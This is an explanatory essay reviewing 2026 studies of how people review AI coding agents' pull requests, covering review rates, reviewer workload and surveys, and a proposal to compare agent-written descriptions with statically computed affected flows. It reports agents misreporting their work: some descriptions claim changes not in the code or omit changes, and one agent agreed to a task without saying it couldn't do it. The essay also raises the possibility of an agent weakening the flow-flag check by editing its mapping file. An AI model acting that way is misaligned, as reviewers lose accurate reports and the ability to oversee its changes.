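*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset that came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. A pull request counted as reviewed if it had at least one comment from a person or an automated reviewer, and 61% had none. Among the reviewed pull requests, 58.8% had comments only from agents, 10.1% only from people, and 31.1% from both. Overall, 16% of the pull requests had a recorded review involving a person.

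Maintainers may have read some of the 84% of changes that Duma and colleagues count as unreviewed, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues may also have missed some written reviews. Their total of 39,122 comments is exactly the number of general discussion comments that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) lists for the same pull requests. That paper also lists 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments attached to them. If Duma and colleagues left these out, the true share with human participation is probably higher than 16%.

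How long a pull request stays open also depends on how people use the agent. Half of Codex's finished pull requests were open for no more than 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, which is too short to review much code. The developers probably either looked at the code in Codex before opening the pull request or didn't read it at all, and the log looks the same in both cases.

Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects to find out whether people treat agents' code differently. The table gives shares of all pull requests, including those without a review.

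| | Agent-written, all popular projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Comments from both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Comments from people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the remaining projects, which had no human-written pull requests, people took part in about 10% of the agent-written ones. The overall figure of 16% for agent-written pull requests may therefore reflect the habits of those projects more than any neglect of agents' code.

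On agent-written changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as asking Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Someone can write an instruction after reading the code carefully, but they can also just be passing on an error message. The researchers put most of the other comments in a category that includes both detailed criticism and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), because they couldn't reliably separate the two. Even a human comment is therefore weak evidence that someone evaluated the code.

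### Conversations about particular lines

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, taken from 54,330 closed pull requests in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each project had at least 100 pull requests reviewed by an AI agent, so the sample leaves out projects that avoid such tools. Only 6,519 conversations began with a person commenting on agent-written code. The researchers identified agents by account name, so code that a developer generated with an agent but submitted from a personal account counts as human-written.

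Conversations that a person started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code. Those about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about agent-written code averaged about 1.97, a small difference of roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments achieved little. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and didn't say that it couldn't create one until the reviewer asked where it was.

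The study also found that the reviewer's opening comments led directly to a code change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code but only 17.5% of those about agent-written code. About two thirds of the conversations with agents were still going at that point because the agent had replied. Among the conversations that had ended, about half in each group led to a change, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore reviewers. Changes did become less likely in later rounds with an agent, so a long exchange may be a sign that the developer should take over.

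Zhong and colleagues also tracked suggested edits, in which a reviewer proposes replacement code that the author can accept. They counted an edit as adopted if the code moved closer to the suggestion and the change survived until the merge. Projects adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from agents and 56.5% of 25,673 from people. Agents and people therefore produced similar numbers of adopted edits, about 14,600 and 14,500, but developers had to deal with some 73,000 unused suggestions from agents, compared with 11,000 from people.

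Some of the unused suggestions were still useful. In a sample of 383 that someone had replied to, 28.7% were wrong, but for 24.0% the developer had applied a different fix. The count of used suggestions leaves out faults that a reviewer correctly pointed out but the author fixed another way.

Suggestions rarely dealt with effects outside the changed code. The category for wider consequences contained 658 of the agents' suggestions, or 0.7%, and too few human suggestions to analyse. This may be partly because a suggested edit replaces lines already on display, so it's a poor way to warn someone about effects elsewhere, such as on the gift-card form. Ordinary comments may raise such problems more often.

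### Changes that only automated reviewers comment on

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a pull request when no person comments. The sample was 2,456 AIDev pull requests that had comments on the code but no formal approval, dismissal or request for changes. Developers merged 45% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

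Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this gap largely to unhelpful automated comments. They used keywords and manual checks to count comments about significant problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, in the 98 pull requests that developers closed without merging. In 59 of the 98, such comments made up 30% or less of the total. But they didn't analyse merged pull requests, where automated comments may have been just as unhelpful. Keywords can also miss a plainly worded warning, such as "this charges the customer twice".

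Lack of interest could explain the gap equally well. If maintainers don't want a change, they may neither comment on it nor merge it, so its only comments are automated. A lower merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since closing faulty pull requests is part of review.

### Duplicated code

An agent that doesn't find an existing function may write another one that does the same job. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. They used a model that represents each function *f* as a list of numbers, v(*f*), so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. The score of a pull request is the closest match between any function it adds and any function that already existed:

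score = max cos(v(f), v(g)), over all new functions f and existing functions g

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to reuse code, but such low averages suggest that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If so, agents might score higher simply because they add functions more often.

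In a wider sample of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' changes expressed less anger and disgust than comments on people's changes. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. The tone of a comment is weak evidence for that, because a reviewer may see no point in getting angry at a program.

Duplicates are also a problem for flow flags. Suppose an agent builds a refund page for an online shop and gives it a private copy of `roundPrice`. When someone later changes the original, the search correctly finds no path to the refund page and raises no flag. But customers may get back a cent more or less than they paid, and a reviewer who trusts the list of flagged flows has no reason to check the refund page.

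### More code and slower reviews at 655 firms

Company records can show how long reviews take and how much work gets finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity, tasks in the planning tool Jira, calendars and records of AI use. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

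The study uses *staggered difference-in-differences*, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose one firm's monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts an agent, while a firm that hasn't adopted one yet goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is (150 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 40 pull requests. This assumes that, without the agent, pull requests would have risen by the same amount at both firms. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because legal approval, security checks and trials delay adoption by different amounts at different firms. The estimate would still be wrong if firms tended to reorganise their teams when they introduced agents.

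The results have changed as the data have grown.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | more | +38.6% |

Chen and Stratton measure delivered software by counting resolved Jira issues, because teams resolve an issue once the work is live. In the November version, the amount of code grew about three times as much as the number of resolved issues. In the August version, they used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no sign that issues had become larger, which would have hidden some of the gain.

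The estimate for delivered software is still unsettled. A preliminary version, which Jellyfish described as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12%, but the November estimate is higher than that. Newer agents, five more months of data or the different set of firms could explain the change.

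App marketplace data also suggest that only part of the extra code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

With 35.7% more pull requests, each waiting 56.1% longer for approval, a firm would have about 2.1 times as many awaiting approval at any moment (1.357 × 1.561), because the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Both figures measure elapsed time, during which a reviewer may be doing other work. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on reviewing rose by 43.4%, while that spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

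Woodruff had argued that most teams approve agents' code without reading it properly, but withdrew that claim after seeing these results. The extra comments suggest that reviewers were engaging with the code, though some comments probably came from automated reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted. People still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which is reassuring given the amount of extra code. But the study has no data on production incidents, and firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more careful than most.

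Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites similar findings from elsewhere, where the extra maintenance fell on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A list of affected flows might let a less experienced colleague do part of the review, such as trying the checkout, but neither study tested this.

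Chen and Stratton also simulated software output over the next five years. In the simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by approving more changes automatically, since a skipped review looks the same as a faster one on a dashboard of approval times.

### How far an agent's description can guide a reviewer

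A busy reviewer will be tempted to rely on the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes itself. Watanabe and colleagues compared the style of these descriptions across the five agents in AIDev. Codex used the most headings and lists, and developers merged 82.6% of its pull requests. They merged only 43.0% of Copilot's, which had long descriptions with many blocks of code. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that a clear structure helps reviewers work faster, but note that the changes themselves may have been simpler or better. With only five agents, it is hard to separate the effect of style from other differences between the products. Watanabe and colleagues also didn't check whether the descriptions were true.

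Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did look for mismatches, in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. They gave each description a score:

s = 0.3 · scope + 0.4 · file types + 0.3 · task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests. The third checks whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A description with a score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) had one.

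The true number is probably higher. In 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, the score flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If the same rates held for the whole collection, there would be about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 weren't a simple random sample, and it leaves out partly accurate descriptions.

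The researchers then sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or incomplete text.

Many of the claimed but missing changes probably came from unfinished work. They made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches, and developers merged only 3.4% of the Copilot pull requests with a serious mismatch. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and labels such as "WIP" (work in progress), which are easy to spot. For the other four agents, developers merged about 62% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 82% of those agents' other pull requests.

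Descriptions that leave out changes are more dangerous for a reviewer who uses descriptions to decide where to look. These omissions were the most common type of mismatch in refactoring, at 40.5%, and a reviewer may expect refactoring to be harmless.

A description can also match the code and still be a poor guide to what the change affects. For the comma rule that broke the shop's gift-card form, the agent might write "Support European price lists in the stock import". This description is short, like the change, and names the right file and task. It doesn't mention gift cards because the agent didn't know they were affected.

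An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Gong and colleagues' score wouldn't detect this, because it compares the description with the changed code, and the code may not show that there was an obstacle. If the shop's agent couldn't open a sample price list and guessed the format, the finished code might look the same as if the agent had read the file.

### Checking the description against a computed list

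An agent that misunderstands a request will usually repeat the error in its description of the change. Static analysis identifies the affected flows from the code alone, so a wrong, incomplete or missing description doesn't alter the list.

A reviewer can therefore compare the two. Let *M* be the set of flows that the description mentions and *F* the set of flagged flows. Two differences are worth checking:

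- F − M contains flagged flows that the description leaves out. For the comma rule, this is the purchase of a gift card. The reviewer can ask the agent whether it considered that flow, but should also try it.
- M − F contains flows that the description mentions but the search didn't flag. If the agent claims to have fixed the order history and there is no flag for it, the fix may be missing from the code, or the map may lack a connection.

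The list and the description come from different sources, so each can include some flows that the other misses. For example, if a description omits 40% of affected flows, the search misses 25%, and the errors are independent, only 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of affected flows are missing from both. The overlap is probably larger in practice, because agents also search the code for dependencies, and both can easily miss a link such as the scheduler's configuration for the invoice e-mail.

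The list doesn't show whether the agent ran its tests, opened the right files or understood the request. It also isn't fully independent if the agent can change how the team produces it. For example, an agent could accidentally remove a flag by editing the file that assigns code to named flows. The team should take the analyser's settings from the shared code and have a person review any pull request that changes them. If the team uses a language model to shorten the list, the model should assess each flow without access to the agent's description. Otherwise, it may drop the gift-card flag because the description mentions only the stock import.

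## Interviews and surveys of reviewers

Interviews and surveys can fill some of the gaps in pull request logs. In *Level Up!*, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the study as an intern there.

Most of the interviewees came from two large repositories, where the researchers first approached the people who had commented on the most pull requests. These reviewers had unusually heavy review loads, so their accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common those problems are.

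The survey ran in July and August 2026. The researchers emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on the company's development platform. About 9% answered enough questions to be included, and 6% reached the end. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to complain, or too busy to reply, so the bias could go either way. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and most comparisons with the time before AI-written code come from about 240 to 320 people, which gives a sampling error of five or six percentage points.

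### Larger changes and authors who can't explain them

Of 322 respondents, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now catch many small errors. Others had little choice, because there was too much code to read line by line.

The table shows how often respondents encountered certain problems compared with before their colleagues used AI to write code. Respondents not counted in the first two columns reported no change.

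| Problem | More often | Less often | At least half the time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| The code looked correct but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | 27% |
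| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

According to these answers, descriptions have improved, but more authors can't explain their changes. Both can happen when an agent writes a fluent description for an author who hasn't read the code. One interviewee said authors answer questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that."

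The interview and survey results differ on some points. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads see more of these problems.

### A fix that broke the usual way of viewing mail

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem. After merging it, the team realised that it broke how everyone views mail "like 99% of the time". The interviewee did not make clear whether the faulty version reached customers.

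Apparently nobody had opened a message in the ordinary way with the new code before the merge. If the mail view called the changed function, static analysis could have flagged "read mail", and a reviewer might have seen the fault by opening one message. If the fix changed a style sheet or a setting, the analysis might have flagged nothing. Many functions in a mail program also lead to "read mail", so reviewers might see that flag often enough to start ignoring it.

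Other interviewees had trouble tracing dependencies. One said the code changes so fast that "it's very difficult to know the interdependencies". Another worked on a team with several open pull requests that depended on one another, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do. Static analysis of one pull request can also miss a call that another open pull request would add, so a team using it to flag affected flows would need to repeat the analysis just before each merge.

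AI reviewers also sometimes miss context. In the survey, 28% of respondents said that at least half the time, AI review gave incorrect feedback because it overlooked relevant code or documentation outside the pull request. One interviewee used AI to show how the parts of a change are related, for example through their dependencies, before deciding where to look.

### Fatigue

Among respondents, 56% said reviewing now leaves them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. 53% said they have less patience and focus for it. One interviewee, who was expected to stay fully in control of the code, said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line.

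Part of the strain comes from code whose purpose is unclear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes practitioners' posts, explains that a reviewer who doesn't know the intent has to reconstruct it before checking the code against it. In one post, a practitioner calls reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". People who post about code review may have stronger opinions than those who don't, but the survey at Newman and colleagues' company had a similar result, with 56% of respondents reporting that they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

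Reviewers used to read changes from reliable colleagues less closely, but one interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's, because a colleague's record is a poor guide to code that an agent wrote. Others feel pushed to hurry, and one said that pull request authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

### AI review and the growing queue

Most respondents (62%) found it difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and 56% said this had become harder since authors began using AI. Most (82%) already used AI review themselves. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. It had made reviewing faster for 68% and slower for 11%.

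Yet people who used AI for review were slightly more likely to struggle to keep up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues think overload leads people to adopt the tools, and one interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The queue can also get longer even when a tool speeds up each review, if the number of changes grows faster.

The 78% figure measures reviewers' satisfaction, and nobody counted the faults they missed. But 54% of reviewers found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that they hadn't examined the change closely enough themselves after relying on AI.

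### The strategies reviewers found most helpful

Respondents chose up to two favourites from 14 changes to how their organisation handles reviews. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own pull requests before submitting them (27%). More context about the author's intent came next (26%), followed by better documentation of what the team knows about the code but hasn't written down (19%). In a separate question about AI tools, respondents also preferred having authors run an AI reviewer on their own changes before human review.

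Reviewers have a reason to like measures that move work to code authors, and Newman and colleagues warn that a strategy people find helpful may not improve reviews. Only 8% of respondents chose better tools or processes for deciding which pull requests to review first. This is weak evidence about flagging affected flows, because none of the 36 strategies in the questionnaire was to display them.

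Reviewers also choose where to focus without special tools. More than half (57%) had become more selective about what they examine in a pull request, 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could add most value, and 36% judged a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it. The researchers estimated how likely each of eight such strategies was to be a reviewer's favourite. The estimates ranged from 9% to 16%, close to the 12.5% each would get if reviewers had no preference.

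One interviewee decides which pull requests are important partly by who wrote them, because "this guy works on these critical areas". That approach would fail for the online shop's new comma rule, because someone working on the stock import wrote it, but it changed gift-card purchases. AI could help with such decisions, but only 25% of respondents used it to prioritise parts of a pull request and 13% to choose between pull requests.

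Newman and colleagues recommend tools that direct reviewers to risky changes. They also warn that such tools may make people worse at finding defects on their own, as the experiments on attention suggest, and propose showing how uncertain the tool is.

### How reviewers triage AI-written changes

Reviewers in other organisations describe similar habits. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. The answers appear to come from the same survey as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which also had 239 respondents from 31 countries, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

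The researchers emailed the survey to 3,873 addresses, which belonged to reviewers from projects that had received agent-written pull requests and developers from other active open-source projects. They also posted it on LinkedIn. The response rate to the emails was at most about 6%, since some respondents may have come from LinkedIn.

In one question, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation, assuming it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

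| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Refactoring that should preserve behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

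Refactoring had the largest gap, which suggests that respondents were less willing to trust an agent's claim that behaviour hadn't changed. The gaps are probably too large, however, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

Acceptance seems to depend more on what a change does than on whether a human or an AI wrote it. For human-written changes, acceptance falls from 86% for cleanup to 8% for security-sensitive code, while the widest gap between human-written and AI-written changes is 33 percentage points. This supports sending changes to human reviewers based on the flows each change affects.

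Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 67% of respondents required passing tests, 57% required a clear description and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was. The most common reasons for postponing or skipping a review were a vague or generic AI-written description (65%), a very large change that the author hadn't divided clearly (51%) and missing tests for new behaviour (51%).

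These rules protect reviewers from badly prepared work. One respondent said it feels unfair if it "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". But they are a poor way to find dangerous changes. The comma rule, for example, would have met all three of the most common requirements if a developer on the stock team had submitted it with passing tests and a clear description.

Some respondents wanted rules based on what a change affects. Rahman and colleagues analyzed 171 proposals for team guidelines, and 15% involved sending risky changes to particular people. One would require "a domain owner review" for AI-written changes to login, permissions or passwords. A third of the proposals involved providing evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database change.

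### The LeadDev survey

In November 2026, LeadDev published a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

Eighty-two percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But manual review can vary widely in depth. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

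In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's architecture and how far its effects could spread. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. These answers suggest a real need for flow flags, but they also help CodeRabbit, which sells a display of a change's possible effects. Some respondents were leaders, who may have been describing reviews they don't do themselves.

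CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, databases and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes skip human review. Few companies could tell whether such a policy was safe, because only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production.

### Comparing the answers with the logs

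LeadDev asked engineers and leaders about their own organisations, whereas Duma and colleagues studied popular open-source projects. This may partly explain why LeadDev's 82% seems hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding that only 16% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. People can also read a change without leaving a comment. Neither figure measures how much AI-written code people read carefully.

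Reviewers also say they demand more evidence from agents than from people, but judging from review logs, they may demand less as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to agents' code and inspecting it less.

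The strongest support for this view is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. However, reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Agents also improved during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. The surveys could also be right, because reviewers can be stricter with agents than with people and still be less strict with agents than they were at first.

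The logs support the complaints about workload. Reviews took longer at the 655 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, and Yu and colleagues found that the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But comments per change increased at the 655 firms, which doesn't fit well with the 47% who say that, more often than before, they review less thoroughly than they want to. Automated reviewers probably wrote some of those comments.

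People may also misjudge gradual changes in their own work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of logged activity in JetBrains programming tools, from October 2022, for 400 developers who adopted its AI assistant and 400 who never used it. The number of deletions rose each month by an average of 102 among the AI users and 8 among the others. Yet half of the 62 AI users in a separate survey said that AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code. These results don't prove that anyone was mistaken, because the survey respondents weren't matched to the people in the logs. AI users also typed much more, which gave them more to delete.

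An experiment by Becker and others, which Sergeyuk and colleagues cite, is clearer evidence of misjudgement. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI assistants, contrary to their own estimates. Both studies concern writing code with older tools, but reviewers may be no better at judging their own speed. Reviewers' answers about the time before AI-written code also depend on memories that may be several years old.

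Some respondents may be stricter in practice than their answers suggest. Only 12.6% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unmodified AI output, while 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the code. Yet a study they cite of projects' written policies found that aggressively closing such pull requests was the most common countermeasure. Respondents may have wanted to sound fair, or projects may become stricter when they receive more pull requests than they can handle.

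Reviewers are least able to report what they overlooked. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order suggests that they may not notice what steers their attention. If researchers asked users of flow flags whether the flags had distracted them from other code, many might sincerely say no even if they had been distracted. A more reliable study would record which flows each reviewer tried, ask reviewers right afterwards what they had checked, and compare both with the faults that later appeared.
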